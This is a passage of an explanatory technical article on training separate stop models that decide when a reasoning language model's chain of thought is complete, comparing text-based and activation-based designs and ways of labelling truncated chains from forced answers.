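# Training a language model to decide when its reasoning is complete

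## Reasoning in steps and the decision to stop

A large language model is a neural network that continues text one token (a word or a fragment of a word) at a time, computing each new token from the text so far. A reasoning model is a language model that has learned to write out intermediate work, called a chain of reasoning, before it answers. In this chain, the model tries an approach, calculates, checks the result and sometimes changes course. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made the practice common. It raises accuracy on hard problems in mathematics, science and programming, but it also takes more time and money because a chain can run to thousands of tokens.

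Something therefore has to determine when the chain is long enough. One option is to train a second model, called the stop model, only for this decision. It reads the reasoning so far and outputs "stop" or "continue". The model that writes the chain is called the reasoner.

### How a chain ends without help

Reasoning traces "really are just text", in the words of the blog post *What Is Reasoning* (2026), and only a few special tokens around them set them apart. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, one marker opens a channel for analysis and another opens a channel for the final answer. DeepSeek's models use an opening token and a closing token, which is the end-of-reasoning token. Once the closing token appears, the model is trained to write the answer next.

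The reasoner arrives at this token in the same way as at any other. At every position the network gives each token y in its vocabulary a score z_y, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(y) = exp(z_y / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T)

The sum runs over all tokens k in the vocabulary, and the temperature T controls how random the choice is. Song, Oh and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThinkBrake* that the odds between two tokens depend only on the difference between their scores. Suppose that at the end of a paragraph the word "Wait" scores 3, the end-of-reasoning token scores 2, and T is 1. "Wait" is then e (about 2.7) times as likely as the end-of-reasoning token, even if the chain already contains the answer. A low chance of stopping also leads to long overruns. If the end-of-reasoning token has a 5 percent chance at every paragraph end, it takes twenty paragraph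 ends to appear, on average.

Does the token at least become more likely once the work is complete? Two results seem to conflict here. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, ran a search that kept several candidate chains alive and ranked each by the average log-probability of all its tokens. In chains that survived this ranking, the end-of-reasoning token came first among the candidates when it appeared. On 100 competition problems, accuracy was 92 percent with 2,609 tokens per response, against 84 percent and 3,419 tokens for ordinary random sampling. They conclude that the model carries the information about when to stop and that ordinary sampling obscures it. (The search also picks different chains, so some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than better stopping.)

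Brown, Fu and Russell (2026) instead held the text fixed in *Settle*. They checked 17,899 points in recorded chains by Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to see whether the probability of the end-of-reasoning token was higher where the answer was right and stayed right. When they compared one such point with one where this was not so, the probability was higher at the first about 53 percent of the time, and guessing would give 50. The findings are compatible because whole chains may carry a signal that hardly shows in the next-token probability at a given moment, and ordinary generation uses only that probability.

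Commercial models offer users a coarser control. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Steering thinking*, Claude models decide for each request whether to think and how much, with an effort setting from "low" to "max" as soft guidance. The equivalent for gpt-oss is one line in the system prompt. These settings shift how much a model tends to reason, but they do not specify where its reasoning on a given question should end.

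### Stopping too early and reasoning on too long

In an invented problem, a shop sells pens at 3 dollars each and adds one free pen for every four a customer pays for. The reasoner has to find the cost of 15 pens, and it writes four paragraphs of 100 tokens each.

| Checkpoint | Tokens so far | What the new paragraph adds | Answer if stopped here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 15 pens at 3 dollars each make 45 dollars | 45 |
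| 2 | 200 | One pen in every five is free, so the customer pays for 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 300 | Check: 12 paid pens earn 3 free ones, 15 in all | 36 |
| 4 | 400 | Perhaps the offer applies only once, so the customer pays for 14 | 42 |

The chain ends after the fourth paragraph and the reasoner answers 42. The right answer is 36.

A checkpoint is a point at which stopping is considered, here the end of each paragraph. The prefix is the question plus the reasoning up to that point. The last column holds the forced answers. To get one, software copies the prefix, appends the end-of-reasoning token and usually a short request for the answer, and lets the reasoner finish. The original chain continues unaffected. However, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* that a reasoner may keep deriving and checking in what should be its final answer.

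Stopping at checkpoint 1 is the first kind of error, because the reasoner has not yet used the offer and one more paragraph would have corrected the answer. Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) call this a premature exit in *Stop When Reasoning Converges*.

Continuing after checkpoint 2 is overthinking, which Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) define in *Thinking Past the Answer* as any continuation beyond the first prefix that yields the correct answer. They call overthinking verbose if the final answer is still correct, since it has only wasted tokens, and harmful if the final answer is wrong. The pen chain's overthinking would have been verbose if the chain had ended at checkpoint 3, but the fourth paragraph made it harmful. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a related pattern, non-termination, in which a model does not detect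 that it has reached the right answer and continues to deliberate or backtrack.

Real chains do this too. In an example from Song and colleagues about placing brackets in an arithmetic expression, the model correctly counted four distinct values, then considered the 14 possible arrangements and answered 14. In a chain recorded by Brown and colleagues, the forced answer reached the correct 107 degrees at 1,235 tokens, changed to 106, and settled on 107 only from 1,573 tokens. The first correct answer can therefore come a few hundred tokens before the answer settles, so a stop model has to target one or the other.

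Redundant reasoning is common, but reasoning that loses a correct answer seems to be rarer. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 64.3 percent of reasoning tokens came after accuracy had first peaked. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) took 379 points at which a small DeepSeek model held a correct answer to a competition problem. They chose the points without regard to how the chain later ended and sampled four fresh continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, and at 348 of the points all four continuations kept the correct answer. On a separate set of chains, using the answer key to stop at the best checkpoint raised accuracy from 77.3 to 79.1 percent and saved 39 percent of the tokens. A simple rule that stopped when forced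 answers agreed saved slightly more tokens, but accuracy dropped to 65.5 percent.

On that evidence, stopping late mostly wastes tokens, while stopping early loses correct answers. The balance may differ for models that reason about images. Caldarella and colleagues found that stopping these models at the first point where their reasoning gave the correct answer beat their normal behaviour by nearly 10 percent on average. A hindsight rule like this also counts lucky guesses as successes. They reply that guessing should matter most in multiple-choice questions, but harmful overthinking was about twice as common in free-form ones. That is a fair reply, though it doesn't show how much of the gain a stop model could capture without the answer key.

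### Three kinds of feedback

To learn when to stop, a model needs some signal about which stops were good.

Outcome feedback depends only on the answer finally given. For the pen chain it comes to a single bit: 42 does not match the key, so the whole chain counts as a failure, including the second paragraph, which was right. Process feedback is a signal for each reasoning step. A grader going through the same chain would accept paragraphs 2 and 3 and reject paragraph 4. Paragraph 1 is debatable, since its multiplication is correct and it merely ignores the offer. (A model trained to produce such step scores is a process reward model.)

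A preference comparison is a judgement that one of two outputs is better. A judge who sees the forced answers from checkpoints 1 and 2, and any explanation given with them, picks the one from checkpoint 2. Comparisons are most useful where no answer key exists, as with advice or a draft letter, because people often find it easier to choose between two drafts than to score either one.

Judges disagree with one another, so turning their choices into a training signal takes a statistical model. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each output a single number u, its utility, and computes the probability of a preference from the difference:

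P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(u_A − u_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

This is the softmax again, with only two options and a temperature of 1. If the utilities are equal, each option has a 50 percent chance of being preferred. The utility gap is u_A − u_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), so if judges prefer A in 75 percent of comparisons, the gap is ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Only gaps matter, since adding 5 to every utility changes no probability.

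The model also assumes that gaps add up. If judges prefer A to B 75 percent of the time and B to C 75 percent of the time, each gap is ln 3, so the gap between A and C is 2 ln 3, and the model predicts that they prefer A to C 90 percent of the time. Actual judges may not fit this prediction, for instance if they look at correctness in one pair and at style in another.

### The scheme in five steps

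With these pieces, the whole procedure is short.

1. Generate reasoning. The reasoner works through many questions and every chain runs to its natural end.
2. Cut each chain at checkpoints, which gives a series of longer and longer prefixes.
3. Elicit a forced answer from every prefix.
4. Judge the forced answers, against an answer key or by preference comparisons.
5. Train the stop model on the judgements, so that from a prefix alone it outputs stop or continue.

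In use, the decision to stop depends only on the stop model's output. The stop model runs at each checkpoint, and when it outputs "stop", software ends the chain and the reasoner answers from the prefix it has. Nguyen and colleagues describe early-stopping methods in general as having similar parts: a function that sets the checkpoints, a verifier that scores the prefix, a rule that turns the score into a decision, and an intervention that ends the reasoning. A trained stop model serves as the verifier and often also as the rule.

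Oh and Lee (2026), in *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents*, built a complete system of this type, StreamStop, for models that act in simulated environments such as an online shop, where the "answer" is the next action. They recorded full chains, cut them every 16 tokens, and had the reasoner choose an action from each prefix, collecting about 2.1 million labelled prefixes. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters processes the prefix, and a small trainable network on top of it outputs the probability of stopping. This language model is much smaller than the reasoner used in both test environments, which has 27 billion parameters.

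Their fourth step differs from the outline above only in that it labels a prefix good when its action matches the one the reasoner chose after its full reasoning. This requires no answer key, but it treats the reasoner's final choice as correct even when it is wrong. In the pen problem, this method would label a prefix good if it gave 42 and bad if it gave 36. A stop model trained on these labels can learn to save tokens, but the labels don't train it to stop at a correct answer that the reasoner later abandons.

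### Why keep the stop model separate

One could skip the second model and train the reasoner itself to emit its end-of-reasoning token at a better moment, but this training can also change the rest of its output because the same weights produce both. When Brown and colleagues trained that token without a penalty for changing the model's other predictions, the model repeated the closing token or gave no final answer, and accuracy fell to 0.03 percent. With the penalty, the model reached 94.4 percent accuracy, compared with 90.5 percent for a separate controller attached to the unmodified model, and used 28 percent fewer tokens. Accuracy alone therefore can't justify a separate stop model. Separation does guarantee that the reasoner stays unchanged, so a bad stop model can cut a chain short but cannot corrupt the reasoning before the cut.

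That guarantee also makes the decision easier to inspect. Because stopping does not change the earlier tokens, Nguyen and colleagues could record one full chain per question, replay it to ten stopping methods, and compare where each would have stopped and what answer would have followed. An engineer can also replay a chain to a single stop model and inspect its output at each checkpoint. Oh and Lee note, however, that StreamStop's probability measures a preference for stopping, not the likelihood that the action is correct. Outsiders may be unable to run such checks, since a stop model that reads text needs the chain's text, which providers of closed models usually hide.

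The last reason is that users differ in how much answer quality they would give up to save a token. A reasoner trained for brevity has one such trade-off fixed in its weights. StreamStop takes a discount factor as an extra input, and a lower factor penalises waiting more, so one trained stop model can serve a range of preferences. In the shopping environment, with the 27-billion-parameter reasoner, full reasoning succeeded in 43.0 percent of tasks and used 5,945 reasoning tokens per task. A discount factor of 0.99 reduced this to 3,464 tokens, with 42.8 percent success, and a factor of 0.98 reduced it to 2,675 tokens, with 40.3 percent success. The trade-off was less favourable in a second environment of simulated science tasks, where the 0.99 setting halved the tokens and success fell from 52.1 to 49.2 percent, a difference within the spread between runs.

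## What a separate stop model reads and how it decides

Separate stop models predate today's reasoning models. Creswell and Shanahan built one at DeepMind, called the halter, two years before o1 (*Faithful Reasoning Using Large Language Models*, 2022).

### The halter

The system answers questions from a supplied list of statements, called the context. One language model selects a few statements, and a second derives a new statement from them without seeing the question. The new statement, called the inference, is added to the context, and the cycle repeats. The halter runs after every inference because nothing else in the loop determines when it should end. Each of these models is a version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned (trained further) for its task.

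In the paper's opening example, the question is which of four measures would best reduce air traffic congestion at a busy airport. The first inference is that an airport runway is a kind of pathway for airplanes, and the second is that congestion falls as runways are added. After each inference, the halter receives the question and the latest inference, followed by "Do you know the answer?" It should output "No" the first time and "Yes" the second. After a "Yes", the halter receives another prompt with the inference and the four choices, and picks the choice that matches best. This prompt leaves out the question so that the halter has to use the inference rather than general knowledge stored in its weights. If the halter doesn't output "Yes" within a fixed number of steps, the system returns "Unknown".

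The training examples come from worked proofs, with the target "No" for every intermediate step and "Yes" for the last. On EntailmentBank, a set of school science questions with proofs, the halter reached the right answer for 88.8 percent of the correct proofs in the test set. On ProofWriter, a set of true-or-false logic problems, it was almost perfect.

Those figures apply only when the reasoning is flawless. When the system had to find its own steps on EntailmentBank, accuracy was 72.4 percent with only relevant facts in the context and 55.9 percent with distractors added. Faulty reasoning probably causes much of this loss, because accuracy on five-step ProofWriter problems was only 38.4 percent even though the halter hardly ever failed on correct proofs there.

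To improve the steps, Creswell and Shanahan trained another model, the value function. It reads the context, the question and the steps so far, and outputs the probability that the reasoning is "correct", meaning that the latest step is valid and lies on the shortest proof. The system generates several candidate steps and continues from the few that score highest. This raised the EntailmentBank results to 83.2 and 72.9 percent. The value function can't replace the halter, because a correct step may still leave the question unanswered, as the first airport inference does.

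Leaving out the questions that ended in "Unknown" raised accuracy again, to 87.5 and 83.7 percent, at least 4 and 11 points higher than on all questions. But when Creswell and Shanahan removed the facts from ProofWriter problems, so that no proof was possible, the system correctly declined to answer 69.7 percent of them but still answered the rest.

No part of the system was trained on the accuracy of final answers. A "Yes" target marks the place where an annotated proof ends, so the halter had no training signal about whether stopping earlier or later would have changed the answer. The halter also reads only one inference at a time. That suits a chain of tidy statements, but a modern reasoning chain may state a result in one paragraph and withdraw it in the next.

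### An external language model that checks for completeness

*FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) gives the stop model the question and all the reasoning so far whenever the reasoner writes one of a preset list of delimiters. The stop model is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary open-weight chat model, prompted to return true if the reasoning is enough to solve the problem and false if it isn't. For the pen problem, it should return false after the first paragraph, because the reasoning has not yet used the free-pen offer, and true after the second. The basic version needs no training.

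With DeepSeek-R1 as the reasoner, FlashThink cut reasoning tokens by an average of 77 percent over four benchmarks, while the average score rose from 87.00 to 87.15. Among four reasoners, the largest drop in average score was 0.9 points. The reduction in tokens varied with the task, from 95 percent for DeepSeek-R1 on competition mathematics to 32 percent for a smaller reasoner on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

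These percentages somewhat overstate the savings because they count only tokens in the reasoning part. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoner normally uses 1,850 tokens to solve 2^8 = 4^x. FlashThink ended the reasoning just after it established that both sides could share a base. The reasoner then solved the equation in its answer, and the whole output came to 137 tokens. That is still a large saving, but the paper's measure doesn't count the reasoning that moved into the answer.

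The measure also leaves out the stop model's computation. Suppose a chain of 4,000 tokens has a delimiter every 100 tokens, which makes 40 checks. If the software stores the stop model's computations for earlier text, the stop model processes each token once, plus a short prompt per check. Otherwise, it rereads the chain from the start at each check, processing 100 tokens, then 200, and so on, for a total of 82,000. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) criticises FlashThink for this heavy computation. It describes a check at every token, but the published algorithm checks only at delimiters. Even so, a 7-billion-parameter model has to run alongside the reasoner, which is a much larger addition for a reasoner with 8 billion parameters than for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion.

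How well the checks work depends on the model that makes them. On school arithmetic, using larger Qwen2.5 models as checkers led to smaller losses in accuracy but also saved fewer tokens, so the smaller ones were apparently approving incomplete reasoning. Jiang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on prefixes that they had labelled by the quality of the resulting answers. On arithmetic, this increased the token savings by about 3 percentage points for each of two reasoners, while accuracy fell by 0.4 points for one and rose by 2.1 for the other. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose by 4.7 points for the reasoner QwQ-32B, but this gain is hard to trust because the training questions came from GPQA's Main and Extended sets, which both contain the Diamond questions used for the test.

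A text checker can also be too strict. Tan, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Zero-Step Thinking*, ran FlashThink's check before the reasoner had written anything, to see whether it could identify questions that need no reasoning. Accuracy and token counts were identical to those of full reasoning for all three reasoners on all four benchmarks, so the check saved no tokens. Yet one of these reasoners, with 7 billion parameters, solved 87.6 percent of the arithmetic problems without reasoning, using 268 tokens, compared with 92.3 percent and 1,687 tokens with reasoning. The check was literally correct, since an empty chain contains no solution, but a stop model needs to predict whether the reasoner would now answer correctly, even if the solution isn't yet in the text.

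### Small networks on the reasoner's activations

Several stop model designs read the reasoner's internal state instead of its text, because the answer it would give depends on the reasoner itself. For each token, every layer of the reasoner computes a list of several thousand numbers, called activations or a hidden state. The reasoner uses the last layer's list to score possible next tokens. A stop model can reuse these lists because the reasoner already computes them.

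*Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning* (Liu and Wang, 2025) describes a stop model called Learn-to-Stop. It is an LSTM, a small recurrent network that carries a running summary from one input to the next. At the end of each sentence, it reads the reasoning model's last-layer activations and outputs a probability of stopping. The reasoning ends when this probability reaches a threshold. The training labels mark the sentence from which the forced answer no longer changes. With 128 units and the 5,120 activations per token of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model as input, the LSTM has about 2.7 million weights, less than a ten-thousandth of the Qwen model's.

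With QwQ-32B on school arithmetic, Learn-to-Stop reduced the average output from 755 to 419 tokens, and accuracy slipped only from 96.8 to 96.6 percent. On competition mathematics it saved 32 percent of the tokens, but accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent. (That test had 100 problems, so the drop is five problems.)

The threshold is a weakness because it varies by task. Liu and Wang tuned it separately for each one and chose 0.50 for general-knowledge questions and graduate-level science but 0.99 for both mathematics sets. An output of 0.6 would therefore end the reasoning on a science question but not on a mathematics problem, and a new subject needs its own validation data. For the science questions, they had 78 training examples and 20 for validation.

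In a hand check of science questions that the reasoner could answer correctly with full reasoning, Learn-to-Stop ended the chain later than necessary in 63.6 percent of cases and at exactly the right place in 18.2 percent. In another 3 percent, the answer was correct but the shortened reasoning did not support it. In the remaining 15 percent or so, it stopped too early and lost the answer. These percentages are consistent with a sample of only 33 chains. Some stops may count as late because the training labels mark where the answer settles, while the hand check was based on where the correct answer first appears.

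*TERMINATOR* (Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues, 2026) decides whether to stop at every token. Its stop model starts as a copy of the reasoner's last layer with a small output network on top. It reads the reasoner's last-layer activations and outputs the probability that the reasoner's final answer has already appeared in the chain. Reasoning ends once this probability is above 0.7 for at least six of the last ten tokens.

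The vote protects against a single stray prediction, but the length of the window makes little difference because the probability rarely drops again after passing the threshold. Access to earlier tokens matters more. The copied layer combines information from the whole chain, and when Nagle and colleagues replaced it with a network that receives one token's activations at a time, a score for predicting the labels fell by 10 to 17 percent.

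They report these results for the reasoner Qwen3-8B:

| Benchmark | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with TERMINATOR | Share of reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 91.1% | 90.7% | 45.1% |
| AIME 2025 (harder competition mathematics) | 74.4% | 69.4% | 70.7% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 94.9% | 95.7% | 69.9% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58.0% | 55.7% | 85.7% |

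Running an extra layer at every token slowed Qwen3-8B from 151.5 to 135.2 tokens per second, or 10.8 percent, and took 368 mebibytes of memory. The 14-billion-parameter version slowed by 7.5 percent, since the stop model still has only one layer while the reasoner is larger. The average response time on MATH-500 still fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds because the chains were so much shorter. Preparing the stop model takes more compute. Nagle and colleagues generated about 110,800 chains per reasoner and had another reasoning model find where the answer first appeared in each, which took an estimated 1,416 GPU-hours. They estimate that the compute saved would match this after about 200,000 prompts if chains ran to 16,000 tokens and TERMINATOR cut 30 percent of those tokens.

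TERMINATOR does worst on hard problems. In about a third of the AIME chains, the answer first appeared in the last fifth of the reasoning, and in those chains the median stop came before the answer. On GPQA, it tended to stop late. It also stopped late on unfamiliar material. A version trained only on programming kept 96 percent of the reasoning on GPQA.

Nagle and colleagues conclude that a stop model has to run at every token, because accuracy averaged over the four benchmarks fell from 77.9 to 61.9 percent when they trained a version that decided only at paragraph ends. However, at the same threshold, that version kept just 24 percent of the reasoning, against 68 percent for the original, and a higher threshold might have recovered some of the accuracy. The comparison shows that a threshold doesn't carry over from one design to another, but it is weaker evidence about how often a well-tuned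 stop model needs to run.

Learn-to-Stop and TERMINATOR both compare a score with a fixed threshold to decide whether to stop. *OS-Pruner* (2026) instead trains a policy to continue only when the expected improvement is worth the extra tokens. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) trains a network to predict outcomes from activations, then fits the stopping decision.

### Text or activations

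A stop model that reads text is easier to move between reasoners than one that reads activations. Jiang and colleagues used the same 7-billion-parameter model, unchanged, with four reasoners. An activation reader may not fit a second reasoner, which can have a different number of activations per token. Even if the number is the same, the activations may have different meanings. Nagle and colleagues trained a separate stop model for each of their four reasoners and do not expect one to work across model families without fine-tuning. An activation reader also needs access to the reasoner while it runs, so only the reasoner's operator can use one.

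An activation reader may behave unevenly across reasoners even when a new one is trained for each. In a test by Tan and colleagues, where the decision came before any reasoning, such a reader skipped reasoning on 90 percent of GPQA questions for a 32-billion-parameter reasoner and 7 percent for a 7-billion-parameter one. Some difference was appropriate, because skipping reduced the smaller reasoner's accuracy far more. But the reader skipped reasoning on 27 percent of the same questions for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoner, which breaks the pattern of skipping less for smaller reasoners.

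A stop model that reads activations needs less compute than one that reads text. *HSRM* (2026), which ranks finished solutions instead of stopping unfinished ones, needs only 2 million parameters because it reuses the activations from the ends of reasoning steps. A model that reads text is much larger and has to process the whole sequence again. StreamStop reduces this computation by using a text model of 1.7 billion parameters, which is still several hundred times the size of Learn-to-Stop's LSTM.

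A stop model can also read a third kind of input, the forced answer itself. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (Dong, Qin and Shah, 2026) trained a small classifier on features of forced answers, including the probabilities the reasoner gave them. In the paper's worked example, a forced answer took only four or five tokens. Forcing answers takes a lot of computation if the answers are long, or if the serving software can't reuse its earlier computations and has to send the prefix again each time. Nguyen and colleagues note that a single forced answer can run to thousands of tokens on some tasks, and that two such answers may be hard to compare. Activation readers don't generate an answer before they stop.

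Strictly speaking, activations contain no more information than the text, because anyone with the reasoner's weights can recompute them from it, but they can make information much easier to extract. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) compared two classifiers that predicted from the first reasoning step whether a chain would fail. One read activations and the other read word frequencies in the text. The activation classifier's chance of ranking a randomly chosen failing chain above a successful one was 0.197 higher, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5. The activations therefore gave access to some signal that the word frequencies missed. A language model that understood the step might find more of that signal in the text, but the comparison did not include one.

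Text is easier for a person to check. If FlashThink stops a chain too early, an engineer can read the same prefix and see what is missing, which takes only one sentence in the halter example. An engineer can't read a list of 5,120 numbers this way, but researchers can look for patterns around the stops. Nagle and colleagues found that the reasoner's confidence in its next token rises sharply, on average, where the answer first appears, and that in 91.5 percent of chains the word "okay" is more frequent before that point than after it. The same patterns appeared around TERMINATOR's own stops, which makes its behaviour plausible but doesn't establish which signals it uses. A readable prefix shows what the stop model had to work with, but the computation that turns it into "true" or "false" is as opaque as that of any other neural network.

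## Turning a cut-off chain of reasoning into training data

Whatever input a stop model uses, its training data consists of prefixes labelled "stop" or "continue". A recorded chain has no such labels, but forcing the reasoning model to answer at the checkpoints provides them.

### Collecting the forced answers

Brown and colleagues had Qwen3-4B write 20 chains of up to 8,192 tokens for each of 50 mathematics problems. Their software places checkpoints at paragraph breaks and at sentence ends followed by a phrase such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". The first checkpoint comes after at least 32 tokens, and the others are at least 16 tokens apart. If a chain has more than 40 checkpoints, the software keeps 40 evenly spaced ones.

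To force an answer, the software adds a "Final Answer" line after the end-of-reasoning token and opens a box, the usual answer format in mathematics benchmarks. The reasoner then writes up to 16 tokens, choosing the most probable token at each step. A grading program compares this answer with the answer key or with the forced answer from the end of the chain. It removes formatting differences, then checks whether the two expressions are mathematically equal, so 2/4 matches 1/2.

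Generating 40,000 forced answers from the 1,000 chains took 32 minutes on a single GPU. This pass only has to run once, because the stored answers are enough to compute all of the following labels.

### Five labels for the same checkpoint

- Correct now: the forced answer matches the answer key.
- Final answer has appeared: this checkpoint or an earlier one gave the answer with which the chain ends.
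- Same as the final answer: the forced answer at this checkpoint equals the one at the end.
- Stable from here on: the forced answers at this checkpoint and every later one equal the one at the end.
- Correct later: at least one later checkpoint gives the correct answer.

The pie-chart problem mentioned earlier, where the correct answer is 107 degrees, shows how these labels disagree. Brown and colleagues recorded the following course:

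| Tokens so far | Forced answer | Correct now | Final answer has appeared | Same as the final answer | Stable from here on | Correct later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1,235 | Not 107 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| 1,235 | 107 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Between 1,235 and 1,573 | 106 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| 1,573 onward | 107 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At 1,235 tokens, only the stability label trains the stop model to continue. The "final answer has appeared" label, the kind TERMINATOR uses, is still "yes" where the forced answer is 106, so a stop model trained on it could learn to stop there and return 106. "Correct later" is "yes" throughout, so it can't determine a stopping point by itself. Combined with "correct now", it identifies the prefixes where more reasoning corrects a wrong answer.

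This chain ends correctly, so the "correct now" and "same as the final answer" columns are identical. They differ in the pen problem, where the second and third checkpoints give the right answer, 36, but the chain ends with 42. The stability label is "continue" at both checkpoints, so it has the same weakness as StreamStop's labels.

In 498 chains that Qwen3-4B wrote for competition problems, Brown and colleagues found 12,013 checkpoints where the forced answer was correct. For 851 of these (7 percent), the forced answer at some later checkpoint was wrong. These 851 checkpoints came from 121 chains, about a quarter of the total. Brown and colleagues also trained the reasoner's own end-of-reasoning token with two kinds of label. Labels that required the answer to stay correct led to 94.0 percent accuracy, while labels that required only a correct answer at the current checkpoint led to 93.1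 percent with 4 percent fewer tokens. The ranking varied under a tighter token limit. A small difference is expected, since the two kinds of label agree at most checkpoints.

### Computing the stability label

Let a_j be the forced answer at checkpoint j, K the last checkpoint before the end of the chain, and a_T the forced answer at the end. E(a, b) is 1 if two answers are mathematically equal and 0 if they aren't. Brown and colleagues follow Liu and Wang in defining the label as a product:

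y_j = E(a_j, a_T) × E(a_{j+1}, a_T) × … × E(a_K, a_T)

A checkpoint's label is 1 ("stop") only if its answer and every later checkpoint's answer agree with the chain's final answer. If the checkpoints give 107, 106, 107 and 107 and the chain ends with 107, the agreements are 1, 0, 1 and 1, so the labels are 0, 0, 1 and 1. Software computes the labels backwards from the end, and when it reaches a disagreement, that label and all earlier ones are 0. The labels in a chain therefore switch from "continue" to "stop" at most once. The grading program counts an answer it can't parse as a disagreement, so one such answer late in a chain can turn all the earlier labels into "continue".

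The formula doesn't use the answer key. If the reasoner gives 42 at the last ten checkpoints and at the end, all ten get the label "stop", whether or not 42 is right. Brown and colleagues defend this by pointing out that the rest of the recorded chain used tokens without correcting the answer. Only 689 of their 40,000 checkpoints had a consistently wrong answer and the label "stop". At another 958, all remaining answers were wrong but kept changing, so the label was "continue". When they added harder problems, the share of labels that would change if based on the answer key rose from 1.6 to 4.8 percent. Accuracy after training was nearly the same with either kind of label.

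Their defence holds for the recorded continuation, but a new continuation might have corrected the answer. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) took chains by Qwen3-14B that had ended with a wrong answer and cut them at several lengths. When the model had to answer at once, 20 to 30 percent of the answers were correct, depending on the questions and the cut. When it could reason at length again from the same prefix, 26 to 38 percent were correct. A wrong ending is therefore not always inevitable, though 36 to 56 percent of the continuations returned to the original wrong answer. A label based on one recorded chain can't show whether the model could have recovered. Sampling several continuations from each prefix, as Zhou, Rong and Lin did with four, can show this, but it takes far more computation than generating a 16-token answer.

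### How much reasoning follows the answer

Min and colleagues measured the share of reasoning tokens that come after a forced answer first matches the chain's final answer. It was 41 to 52 percent across five reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They describe these tokens as reasoning after the model has committed to its answer, which is slightly too strong because the forced answer can still change before the chain ends. In the pie-chart chain, their count would start at 1,235 tokens and include the stretch where the forced answer changes to 106 and back.

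Brown and colleagues used the stricter criterion that the answer is correct and stays correct. Of 500 chains by Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, 88 percent reached such an answer before the end, and half of these did so within the first 21 percent of the chain. This is even earlier than the point Min and colleagues found, but MATH-500 is easier than most of their five benchmarks, and the 21 percent figure excludes chains that never settled on a correct answer.

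In a set of chains limited to 16,384 tokens, stopping at the first lasting correct answer would have reduced the average length from 4,809 to 2,065 tokens and raised accuracy from 94.0 to 95.4 percent. But finding that point requires the answer key and the rest of the chain, which a stop model doesn't have.

### What agreement between answers misses

If the answer is fixed so early, software could force answers as the chain grows and stop when several in a row agree. But agreement with earlier answers is weaker evidence than the stability label, because the label also covers later answers.

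In an example from Dong and colleagues, two people's ages are in the ratio 7 to 11 and add up to 162, and the question is how old the older one, Allen, will be in ten years. The correct answer is 109. Qwen3-32B's forced answers were 99 after 0 and 128 tokens, 112 after 256, 119 after 384, and 109 after 512, 768 and 1,024. A rule that stopped at two matching answers would have returned 99 after 128 tokens, which is an intermediate result, Allen's present age.

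Min and colleagues applied two such rules to recorded chains and noted the forced answer at the first point where each rule would have stopped. The agreement rule required three identical answers in a row, and its answer was wrong in 64 percent of cases. The confidence rule required the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities to be above 0.95, and its answer was wrong in 44 percent. The full chain reached the correct answer in 55 percent of the agreement rule's failures and 42 percent of the confidence rule's. Roughly one stop in three under the agreement rule, and one in five under the confidence rule, would have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. These averages give hard competition problems a lot of weight. On MATH-500 alone, the failure rates were 37 percent for the agreement rule and 28 percent for the confidence rule.

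Requiring more matching answers helps only to a point. Min and colleagues tested requirements of one to eight matching answers with one reasoning model on two hard benchmarks and found no setting that was both safe and efficient. Part of the problem is that answers often agree too early. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026), three answers agreed in 679 of 684 chains, and in half of those they agreed within the first tenth of the chain, where agreement was least reliable.

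A forced answer also doesn't show whether the reasoning before the cut supports it. Min and colleagues had a language model grade this support from 10 to 100. Full chains averaged 51.8, while chains cut by two rules based on forced answers averaged 46.5 and 46.7. Nguyen and colleagues also use a language model as judge, but they score correct and incorrect answers separately, so that a rule's wrong answers don't lower the score for its correct ones. Their judge also records what is wrong with the reasoning, such as a missing derivation or a contradiction with the answer. None of the five labels measures whether the reasoning supports the answer. Where people will read the shortened chain as an explanation, such a judge could be used to remove "stop" labels from prefixes that don't support their answer.

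### Reasoning that continues inside the answer

All these labels assume that reasoning stops at the end-of-reasoning token. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, inserted the token at points chosen by two early-stopping rules and checked whether the reasoner wrote it again in its answer. A repeated token would indicate that the reasoner had continued reasoning after the first one.

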